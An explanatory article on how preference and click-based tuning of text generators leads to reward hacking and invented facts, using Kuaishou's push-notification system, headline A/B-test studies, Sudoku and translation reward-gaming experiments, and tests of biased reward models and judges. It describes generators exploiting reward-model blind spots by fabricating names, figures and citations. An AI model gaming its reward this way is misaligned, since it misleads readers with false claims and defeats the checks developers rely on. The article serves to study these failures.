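# Reward hacking and factual drift in text generators trained on preferences and engagement

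## How text generators are trained on preferences and clicks

A text generator is a language model used for a particular kind of writing, such as article summaries, the body text of advertisements or chat replies. Companies rarely use such a model straight after its initial training. They tune it further to produce more of what people choose, rate highly or click on. This tuning is much of the reason chat assistants follow instructions at all. But a famous name or an exact figure can attract clicks or good ratings whether or not it is accurate, so a model tuned on clicks and ratings may learn to supply names and figures it has no basis for.

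### From pretrained model to reward model

In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants a line of advertising for a kettle and supplies only the facts "steel, 1.7 litres, two-year guarantee".

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Given the shop's three facts, it might write an advertisement or carry on the list, since lists of product features usually continue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model to imitate chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write and label data, and used about 13,000 prompts for this first stage. After SFT, the kettle model reliably writes competent but slightly dull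 copy, such as "A 1.7-litre steel kettle, guaranteed for two years."

The next stage needs preference pairs, each made up of two texts for the same input, with one marked as better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. Clicks can also determine which text is preferred. For *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers collected advertisements that differed only in their body text, kept those that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times shown) as preferred. If the kettle model's second attempt reads "The kettle 50,000 households switched to this winter" and draws more clicks, it becomes the preferred text in the pair, even though nobody told the model about any households.

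A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is usually another language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for any input and text. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two texts have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the plain kettle line has a reward of 1 and the line about households has a reward of 3, the formula gives the second an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score texts that no person has read, which makes large-scale optimisation practical but also means that nobody checks those scores for mistakes.

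### The objective and its solution

In the last stage the generator itself changes. (Papers on reinforcement learning call the generator the policy.) The usual aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(generator ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution of texts has moved from that of the starting model, normally the SFT model. It is the average, over texts the tuned generator writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the tuned generator and its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the two standard reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on texts like those it learned from, and without the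 penalty the generator can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The problem has an exact solution:

new probability of a text = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that input add up to one. Suppose the SFT model writes the plain kettle line one time in ten and the line about households one time in a hundred. With β = 1, the first probability is multiplied by about 2.7 and the second by about 20, and then both are divided by Z. The plain line goes from ten times as likely as the household line to about 1.4 times as likely. With β = 0.5, the household line, with its invented figure, becomes more than five times as likely as the plain line.

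The formula depends only on the reward and the starting probability, so truth affects the result only to the extent that one of them already reflects it. The KL penalty can keep an invented claim rare if the starting model seldom produced it, but the penalty does not distinguish invented claims from other departures from the starting model.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it sums over every text the model could write. Practitioners approach the solution by other routes.

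Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works by trial and error. The generator writes a batch of texts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates the scores to expect. An update then makes texts that score above this estimate more probable and the others less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, proposed a clipped objective. Once an update has shifted a probability by a set fraction, shifting it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping keeps each update small, but many updates can still add up to a large change, which the KL penalty limits.

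Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. The generator writes a group of texts for one input, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each text's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of texts that scored above the average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites lower memory use as a practical advantage, since training needs two copies of the model instead of three.

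Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the generator's own probabilities. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the input. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula when both texts have the same input. This leaves a simple classification loss on preference pairs, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other and pushes hardest where the generator currently ranks a pair the wrong way round. If the text with the 50,000 households is the preferred one in a pair, DPO trains the generator directly on that preference.

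PPO, GRPO and DPO all change the generator's weights, but best-of-n selection does not. The generator writes n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system serves the one with the highest score. Selection still moves the output away from what the generator would have written unaided. Papers commonly give the KL divergence of this shift as log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound. They also proved that the selected text can beat an ordinary sample at most n/(n+1) of the time. For 16 candidates, the KL divergence is therefore at most about 1.8 and the win rate at most about 94%.

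Best-of-n can output an invented figure if, say, one draft in 16 mentions the households and the reward model scores that draft highest. But this does not make the generator more likely to invent figures in later drafts. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also place different demands on the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every text correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

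### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. The invented households are a shortcut of this kind, because they raise the reward without making the text better. Overoptimisation means training past the point where the text improves as the reward rises. Many papers, including Meta's, treat the two terms as synonyms. The distinction is useful because a generator can exploit a flaw from the first day of training, while its average text is still improving.

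The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

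The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − bd) under best-of-n and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000.

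Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty, which some rely on as a safeguard, did not improve gold scores at a given distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

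In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a model can safely be optimised against a learned reward, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, which used best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, closely matched the predicted dependence on data. This suggests that more data helps, but slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justifies a KL budget only about 2.3 units larger.

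These results have a limitation when applied to invented facts, because the gold model in these experiments is itself a model of preference. When its score falls, the text has become less like what people prefer, but not necessarily less true. If people like invented figures, the gold score could rise as the text includes more of them, and the curves would show no sign of a problem. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the reward model and people's preferences, not the gap between those preferences and the truth.

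*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), covers both gaps because it compares the reward with everything the developers want, including truthfulness. Its central idea, the "proxy compression hypothesis", starts from the fact that a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different texts can get the same score. A scorer given only the text cannot distinguish a sales figure taken from the shop's records from an invented one, and the invented one is easier to produce. Optimisation pushes the generator towards such blind spots, and where developers retrain the reward model alongside the generator, the two may come to share them. The survey sorts the results into four levels, from surface features such as length, through fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, to tampering with the tests themselves. It also collects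 later evidence that the rise and fall Gao and colleagues found occurs with DPO too, which has no separate reward model.

The evidence on factual errors is too weak to support Wang and colleagues' description of the eventual decline as a "structural guarantee". In the InstructGPT work, on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. The tuning included both SFT and preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, but it does show that a pipeline that includes human preferences can reduce fabrication.

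### Faithfulness and factuality

"Making things up" covers two different faults, unfaithfulness and factual error. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of both faults in one sentence. A news article reported that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article, so the addition was factual but unfaithful. The same summary called him "Zac Goldwin", which was neither factual nor faithful. A summary can also be faithful but false if it accurately repeats a mistake in its source.

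Details that a summariser adds without support from the source are seldom correct. Maynez and colleagues had people check several systems' summaries of 500 articles, and over 90% of the details added from outside the article were wrong. Those systems date from 2020, and newer ones contain more factual knowledge.

The word "hallucination" can cover both unfaithful and false statements, and researchers disagree about its definition. Maynez and colleagues apply it to anything the source does not support, including the correct 2016. *HalluLens* (2025) defines it by the model's input and training data, so an answer that was once accurate but is now outdated is false but not a hallucination. For names and figures in persuasive text, the most useful definition is a narrow one, a statement presented as fact that neither the source nor the world supports. Factual drift is a rise in unfaithful or false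 statements as a generator is optimised for a reward. Showing it requires error counts from before and after the optimisation, on comparable inputs, because a finished model with a high error rate may have started out that way.

### What a click or a rating records

A click on the kettle advertisement records that somebody saw the line and wanted to see more. That person had not yet reached the shop's page and had no access to its sales records, so a true figure of 50,000 would have looked the same. The click log contains no information about the source, so it cannot measure faithfulness, and it reflects factuality only when a reader knows enough to be put off by a false claim. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, encountered this problem in its push notifications. *PushGen* (2025) reports that idols' names and specific numbers often raised clicks substantially.

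Sharing is hardly better as a signal. In the survey experiments that *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews, people could often tell true headlines from false ones when asked to judge accuracy, but whether a headline was true had very little effect on whether they said they would share it.

Ratings should be a better signal than clicks, since a rater reads the whole text and is paid to think about it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested such ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers gave summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers overall scores from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the input also lowered it, but by much less.

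Tone also influenced the raters. Hosking and colleagues had models write more and less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those found in their own careful checks of a subset. The crowdworkers missed errors of fact and faithfulness in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. More assertive text also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model fitted to ratings like these is likely to favour the assertive tone in which raters miss more errors.

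## Why Kuaishou did not train its push notifications on clicks

Kuaishou had strong commercial reasons to train a text generator on clicks. It sends push notifications, a line or two of text on a phone's lock screen, to get users to tap. Templates are good enough for creators a user already follows. But Kuaishou also promotes a small pool of high-quality videos from outside the user's own circle, and each needs its own text. Staff could write only a few thousand of these a day. Click data was easy to collect, since the company could send different users different notifications for the same video and count the taps.

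Kuaishou's engineers explored DPO, PPO and GRPO but kept all three out of the live system because they worried that a generator trained on clicks would start making things up. *PushGen*, the paper on the system they deployed instead, mostly describes how that system works and covers this decision in only three short paragraphs.

### How the system writes and chooses a notification

The text generator works from a detailed caption and has no access to the video. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes the caption from the video's frames, speech transcript, title and category. The engineers split the work this way mainly to save computing power, but the caption also gives them a written record to check a notification against. The caption can introduce errors, however. If the captioning model mistakes a lookalike for a famous singer, the generator may repeat the mistake,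 and the notification will match the caption but be false.

The generator is an 8-billion-parameter model that Kuaishou fine-tuned on about 70,000 notifications from a much larger archive. Each notification had to have been shown more than 800 times and have a click-through rate above 0.6%. Of the views after a tap, fewer than 40% could be short and more than half had to be long. A second filter dropped the weakest fifth on these measures within each topic. Another language model then labelled every example with a style, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. In use, the system requests several styles for each video so that the candidate notifications differ.

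The last stage is best-of-n selection with a reward model. The reward model is a version of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model that works well for classification. It estimates the probability that the first of two notifications has the higher click-through rate. Kuaishou trained it on A/B tests, in which different groups of users received different notifications for the same video. The engineers had also tried to predict each notification's click-through rate separately, but the rate also depended on the creator's popularity and the video's quality. Comparing two notifications for the same video removes those influences.

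The reward model identified the winner in 73.58% of pairs. Its accuracy rose with the gap between the two click-through rates, from 70% on the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to 79% on the quarter with the largest. Click tests are noisy, so some of the model's apparent mistakes are probably due to chance in the test results. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) found that when news publishers repeated an A/B test of two headlines, the same headline won only 74% of the time. News sites and phone notifications differ too much for this to be a strict upper limit on the reward model's accuracy.

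Offline accuracy was an imperfect guide to live performance. A BERT model about twice the size of the smaller one scored slightly higher offline, at 73.77%, but did worse when the engineers compared the two on live traffic, so they kept the smaller model.

Kuaishou then tested the whole system against its predecessor, which wrote notifications with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. The new texts replaced the old ones in 85.2% of sends, and the click-through rate on those notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those written by people, it rose by 4.026%. Daily users rose by 0.067%, or 67,000 for every 100 million. The increase was larger among people who used the app less, at 0.196% for moderately active users and 0.176% for the least active.

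So a small generator with a good selector got more clicks than a model more than 80 times its size. The engineers report only clicks and usage, so their results don't show whether the winning notifications were more or less accurate than the ones they replaced.

### What the clicks rewarded

The engineers begin explaining why they avoided preference training with what they call entity salience, the pull of idols' names and specific numbers. They regard it as a natural preference, and there is nothing wrong with it when the idol really is in the video, since fans want to know. But training on clicks does not teach a generator to use the name only for those videos, and the engineers call the hallucinations that can result "unacceptable" in push notifications.

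This worry is easy to understand because the reward model's input, as printed in *PushGen*, consists only of the two notifications. For a video of a woman folding dumplings at a market stall, one draft might read "Nobody at this market folds dumplings faster" and another "She taught a pop star to fold 60 dumplings a minute". If notifications with celebrities and numbers tend to win the A/B tests, the second draft will get the higher score, whether or not the caption mentions a pop star.

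Adding the caption to the reward model's input would be simple but not enough. Users click before they watch the video, so training on click labels would hardly teach the model to check names against the caption. That would require labels that record whether the notification matches the video.

In the paper, Kuaishou gives no hallucination rate for the deployed system or for any version trained with reinforcement learning, and it includes no outputs from the reinforcement learning experiments. The engineers write only that amplified salience "can result in" hallucination, so a reader cannot tell whether they saw their models invent celebrities or only expected it. Preference training may also have disappointed them in other ways.

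The decision carries some weight because Kuaishou earns its money from attention and had an incentive to use whatever produced the most clicks. But it is best read as the judgement of engineers who knew their data well, and it doesn't show how large the problem is. The engineers plan to return to reinforcement learning, with checks on the content to constrain the reward.

Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, also used selection for its email subject lines. Meta instead trained its advertising generator on a reward derived from clicks, and *RELATE* (2026) describes an advertising system that uses reinforcement learning with rewards for conversions and for meeting set constraints.

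### How training amplifies a rare invention

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice between training and selection matters. Suppose that 2% of the fine-tuned generator's drafts contain a fabricated celebrity name, that the name adds 0.5 to the reward, and that the drafts are otherwise equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a draft with the name would beat one without it 62% of the time, which is a modest advantage.

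In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, a β of 0.1 makes the fabricated name worth a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The share of texts that contain it becomes:

0.02 × 148 / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98) ≈ 0.75

An error that appeared in one draft out of 50 now appears in three out of four, even though the reward model scores drafts with the error only slightly higher.

For best-of-16 selection, the worst case is that a draft with a fabricated name always wins if there is one. The system then serves a fabrication unless all 16 drafts are clean:

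1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28

The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

| Method | Setting | Texts with a fabricated name |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator alone | one draft | 2% |
| Training with a KL penalty, at the optimum | β = 0.5 | 5% |
| | β = 0.2 | 20% |
| | β = 0.1 | 75% |
| Best-of-n selection, worst case | n = 4 | 8% |
| | n = 16 | 28% |
| | n = 64 | 73% |

Selection limits the shortcut but does not remove it. With 16 candidates, the fabricated name could still appear 14 times as often as in the generator's unselected drafts, and with about 69, the worst case would match the 75% from training. The risk therefore depends heavily on the number of candidates, which Kuaishou does not publish.

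Both calculations describe extremes. A fabricated draft with an advantage of 0.5 would not win every time, since a clean draft with a better hook could easily outscore it. The true figure for best-of-16 would lie between 2% and 28%, depending on how much the drafts differ in other ways. Training runs also often stop before they reach the optimum. A stronger KL penalty helps too, as the row for β = 0.5 shows, but it would also limit good changes. A better opening worth 0.5 would become at most 2.7 times as likely, instead of up to 148 times.

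Selection also makes a flawed reward model easier to fix, which the table doesn't show. If the engineers discover that their reward model overrates notifications about celebrities, they can replace it and serve better notifications the same day, because the generator has not changed. After reinforcement learning, they would have to retrain the generator or go back to an earlier version.

This advantage depends on keeping the selected texts out of later training data. Suppose the company fine-tuned a new generator on the notifications it had served, and the new generator learned to fabricate names at the same rate as its examples. In the worst case, its drafts would contain fabricated names 28% of the time, and best-of-16 selection from those drafts would yield a fabrication more than 99% of the time. Two rounds of this seemingly cautious method would do more damage than one round of reinforcement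 learning. Kuaishou draws its training examples from past notifications, but *PushGen* does not specify whether the system's own output will join them.

Clicks influenced Kuaishou's generator even though the company decided against preference training. The filters favour past notifications with high click-through rates, and the training gives those notifications more weight. The effect of the weights is mild. Among notifications shown at least 10,000 times, one with a click-through rate of 4% counts about a fifth more than one with a rate of 2%. By comparison, the fabricated name in the example above gained a factor of 148.

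The filters also offer some protection that a pure click reward lacks, because viewers' watching behaviour carries some information about whether the text matches the video. A fan who taps on a notification about an idol and finds only dumplings will probably leave within seconds. If enough fans do this, the notification fails the test on short views and never becomes a training example. Kuaishou doesn't report how well the filters catch false claims, and they would miss a wrong number that viewers had no way of noticing.

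*HGenPush* (2026) takes this idea further in a different part of the notification pipeline. Its reinforcement learning uses what people do after they tap. For example, watching a video properly adds 2 points, while leaving quickly subtracts 2, a dislike subtracts 5 and a report subtracts 10. This training only affects which video to recommend and involves no text generation, so it cannot teach a model to invent a name. Nobody has shown that the same reward would stop a text generator from making things up, though it might at least penalize the inventions that disappoint people most.

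A more direct remedy is to remove unsupported drafts before the reward model scores them, so that a high score can't get them selected. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of notification systems, proposes a factuality filter at this point. If the filter caught 80% of the fabrications in the example, the worst case for best-of-16 would fall from 28% to about 6%. A real filter would miss some fabrications and also discard some good drafts.

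Agrawal's survey needs some care as a source on Kuaishou. It says the company's system had 3.2 times the lexical diversity of templates and 18% higher engagement after four weeks, but neither figure appears in *PushGen*.

### Do names and numbers raise clicks?

The whole argument depends on the claim that names and numbers attract clicks, but Kuaishou gives no figures to support it. The closest public evidence comes from news publishers, who have run hundreds of thousands of A/B tests of different headlines for the same article. These tests support the claim about numbers, though the effect is small, and offer little support for the claim about names.

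The most direct evidence on numbers comes from a preregistered study, *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*. It covered 7,371 headline experiments at the Washington Post and 22,664 at Upworthy, an American site known for clickbait. Including at least one numeral in a headline raised clicks by 3.6% at the Post and 5.2% at Upworthy, after controlling for other features of the headlines.

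The same researchers ran an experiment with 765 people to find out why. Participants chose headlines with "3" more often than headlines with "several" or "three". A liking for precise information can't explain the preference for "3" over "three", because the two are equally precise. Participants still preferred "3" when the words were printed in an eye-catching font. The researchers concluded that people use a rule of thumb that numerals signal valuable information.

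If readers respond to the numeral itself, a made-up figure should attract about as many clicks as a real one, and a generator trained on clicks could earn its reward by inventing numbers. But whenever the source contains a number, a writer can get the benefit honestly by writing "3" instead of "three".

Other studies of numbers in headlines are less consistent. Chartbeat, which runs headline tests for publishers, analysed almost 10,000 of them and found that headlines with numbers won more often than chance would predict, but their click-through rates relative to the winning headline were not significantly higher than average. Chartbeat's *The Enhanced Art of Writing Headlines* later reported that numbers were associated with more readership in around 100,000 tests, but did not give the size of the effect.

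Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment*, found that numbers in headlines had no significant effect in the newsletters of Blendle, a Dutch service that sold individual newspaper articles. Their evidence is weaker because they compared headlines for different articles and had far fewer headlines. They also found that when Blendle's editors rewrote 1,828 newspaper headlines to attract clicks, the number containing a numeral rose from 12 to 246. The editors watched their click statistics closely and had apparently adopted numbers as a technique, even though the data didn't show a benefit.

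The results for names are mostly null. Chartbeat found that including a person's name had little predictive power, and Hagar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 140,918 tests on 293 news sites. They started with over a thousand features of each headline and used a statistical model to remove those that did not help predict clicks. This removed the features for both names and numbers. Using the remaining features, the model could pick the winner of a two-headline test 61% of the time.

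This null result may not apply directly to Kuaishou, because Hagar and colleagues had no measure of fame and counted a local councillor the same as a film star. Their model also included a numerical summary of each headline's meaning, which may already have captured the effect of particular names. Their study is good evidence that adding just any name doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether an idol's name helps among that idol's fans.

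A name can even reduce clicks by revealing too much. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) scored the headlines in 8,977 Upworthy experiments for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words describe. They gave every name of a person, place or organisation the highest score and ignored numerals. The more concrete headlines got more clicks in the vaguest 8.7% of tests, but fewer in the most concrete 50.9%.

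The differences in click-through rate were moderate even at the extremes. When all the headlines in a test were as vague as any in the data, the statistical model predicted a rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. When they were all as concrete as any in the data, it predicted 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. This fits the study's theory that people click when they know enough to be curious but not enough to be satisfied. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

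*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern in 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Words such as "he", "she" and "her" were more common in the winning headlines, as were "a" and "an". A headline about "a teacher" and what "she" did leaves out her name, which may be part of its appeal, but the researchers didn't test names directly. The study's simple features predicted the winner only 54% of the time.

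In 2024 the team behind the Upworthy Research Archive reported problems with the random assignment of readers in 22% of the tests. The team and researchers from six earlier studies rechecked those studies' findings, and none changed materially.

The features that attract clicks depend on the audience and are hard to predict, and the field evidence does not show that famous names and exact figures work everywhere. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, another analysis of the Upworthy experiments, found that earlier research and industry advice often identified features that mattered but could be wrong about whether they helped or hurt. In the tests that Hagar and colleagues studied, the only individual words that helped the model were "here" and "this", both typical of headlines like "This is what happened next". A generator trained on those clicks might learn to be vague, which is annoying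 but doesn't require inventing anything. Kuaishou's users seem to click more on notifications that mention celebrities and figures, so training on their clicks would encourage a generator more strongly to make things up.

Even an effect of 4% or 5% can cause trouble. Kuaishou's reward model is trained only on which notification in a pair had the higher click-through rate, not on how much higher it was. If each notification is shown enough times to average out the noise, one that is reliably 5% better will win nearly every comparison. A feature that wins 90% of otherwise equal pairs is worth 2.2 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry formula, more than four times the 0.5 in the example above. The incentive to invent a number therefore depends on how consistently notifications with numbers win, even if their advantage in clicks is small.

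## Experiments on what reward models mistake for quality

Tracing how a reward comes to favour invented details is hard in a commercial system such as Kuaishou's. Researchers can follow the whole process in smaller experiments, where they control the training data and know the right answers. The clearest examples come from *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022). Some of its reward models were more than 99% accurate on examples kept out of their training, yet the generators trained with them produced mostly bad output.

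### How a bad pattern earns a high reward

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku as a text-generation task because a computer can check the answers. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid and had to write the rest. The reward model estimated the probability that the finished grid was valid.

The researchers first imitated careless labelling. Among a million example grids, they marked 500 invalid ones as valid and made all 500 end in 7. No other grid in the data ended in 7. The reward model judged 99.3% of held-out grids correctly but accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to around 85%, and the share that were valid never reached 15%.

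A generator trained only to imitate the grids marked as valid, including those marked so by mistake, got 74.7% right. An imitator tends to reproduce a mistake about as often as it appears in the training data, which here was one time in a thousand, whereas reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, even if it was rare in the data.

A reward model can also learn the wrong pattern from correct labels. In another Sudoku dataset, 99.9% of the invalid grids happened to repeat a number among their last nine numbers, so a reward model could label almost every grid correctly by checking only those nine. Its held-out accuracy was 99.9%. Early in training, the generator wrote mostly grids with no repeat in the last nine numbers. These earned an average reward of 0.98 out of 1, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

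The same thing happened with real translations from Chinese to English. Here the reward model learned from experts' annotations to predict whether each word was free of errors. The experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and after reinforcement learning more than three-quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 to 21.0 at best. In another run, the generator overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had seldom marked as wrong, and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. Pang and colleagues list proper nouns among the features that could gain a reward by coincidence.

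The remaining cause is covariate shift, in which the generator starts writing texts unlike any the reward model was trained on. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model only on grids ending in 1, and it was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids that also ended in 1. It wrongly passed 0.1% of invalid grids that ended in 1, but 65.9% of those that ended in another number. The generator's reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

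Even a reward for faithfulness can fail under covariate shift, when the texts being scored differ from those the reward model was trained on. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on the scores of a classifier that judged whether a summary agreed with its source. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or parts of words), but more than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs were two tokens or fewer, so they contained almost nothing that could be false.

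They also trained a German-to-English translator on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Its test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. BLEURT hardly penalised the repetition because its training data contained very few repetitive texts. A strong KL penalty did not solve the problem.

An invented celebrity could also be a case of covariate shift. Suppose staff wrote most of the notifications in a company's click data and named only people who appeared in the videos. The reward model would learn from this data that names attract clicks, but every name in its training examples would be accurate. It would first have to score false names when the generator began to write them.

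Pang and colleagues used small, specialised models and designed the Sudoku data to cause failures. Their results show that a reward model's high held-out accuracy does not guarantee safe training, but they do not show how often training goes wrong in practice.

### Reward models compared with human judges

Larger reward models also respond to surface features, often more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on a popular collection of preference pairs. They also tested three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as model judges, prompting them to choose the better of two texts.

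The researchers varied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and produced two answers to each question that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the answer with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. Both strongly favoured lists. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The model judges particularly favoured flattery, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

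Small imbalances in the training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of the reward models' training pairs, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. Jargon may not have been the reason for this slight preference, but a reward model can still learn to use jargon as a sign of quality.

Reward models' preference for vague answers complicates the idea that they encourage invented details. On questions about language-processing research, the models chose a vague answer over a specific one about 61% of the time, while the human judges, who were the researchers themselves, usually preferred the specific one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators seldom penalise vague claims because such claims are hard to prove wrong. A generator trained on such a reward might avoid exact figures altogether.

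### Invented references and figures

Other studies have found the opposite preference. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias", in which model judges favor answers with cited authorities, numbers and complex terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that this encourages hallucination, because the judges neglect the accuracy of the details.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured the effect in 18 judges, including seven reward models. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model added either citations or figures and technical terms to the worse answer, and removed the same feature from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

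| Judge | Type | Citations | Figures and technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general language model | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general language model | 28.2% | 45.5% |
| JudgeLM-7B | fine-tuned as a judge | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 12.4% | 26.8% |

Figures and terms had their largest effect on Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned as a judge, which changed 75.1% of its correct verdicts. The most affected reward model changed 38.2%. The weakness is common, but the Skywork model shows that even a fairly small reward model can largely avoid it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Skywork's larger and cleaner training data.

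Some of these changes are probably due to instability. Across all nine features that applied to the Skywork model, rewriting made 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts correct. The tests also mix numbers with technical terms and alter both answers, so they can't isolate the effect of adding one number.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness. Two of the reward models chose the better answer in about 83% of the unaltered pairs, but one changed 11.4% of its correct choices after rewriting and the other changed 23.3%.

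The evidence on references is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which fake references swayed both human and model judges. But in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding references to answers did not make GPT-4o mini favor them, and it often called the references unnecessary and marked the answers down. Those experiments added references to answers that didn't need them, and at least one version used real references from reputable sources. An invented study that appears to support the answer's main claim might be more persuasive.

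Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied how citations affect language models in general. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and found that either kind of citation made seven models hallucinate more. Fabricated citations attached to true claims raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited publication made almost no difference, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the presence of a citation.

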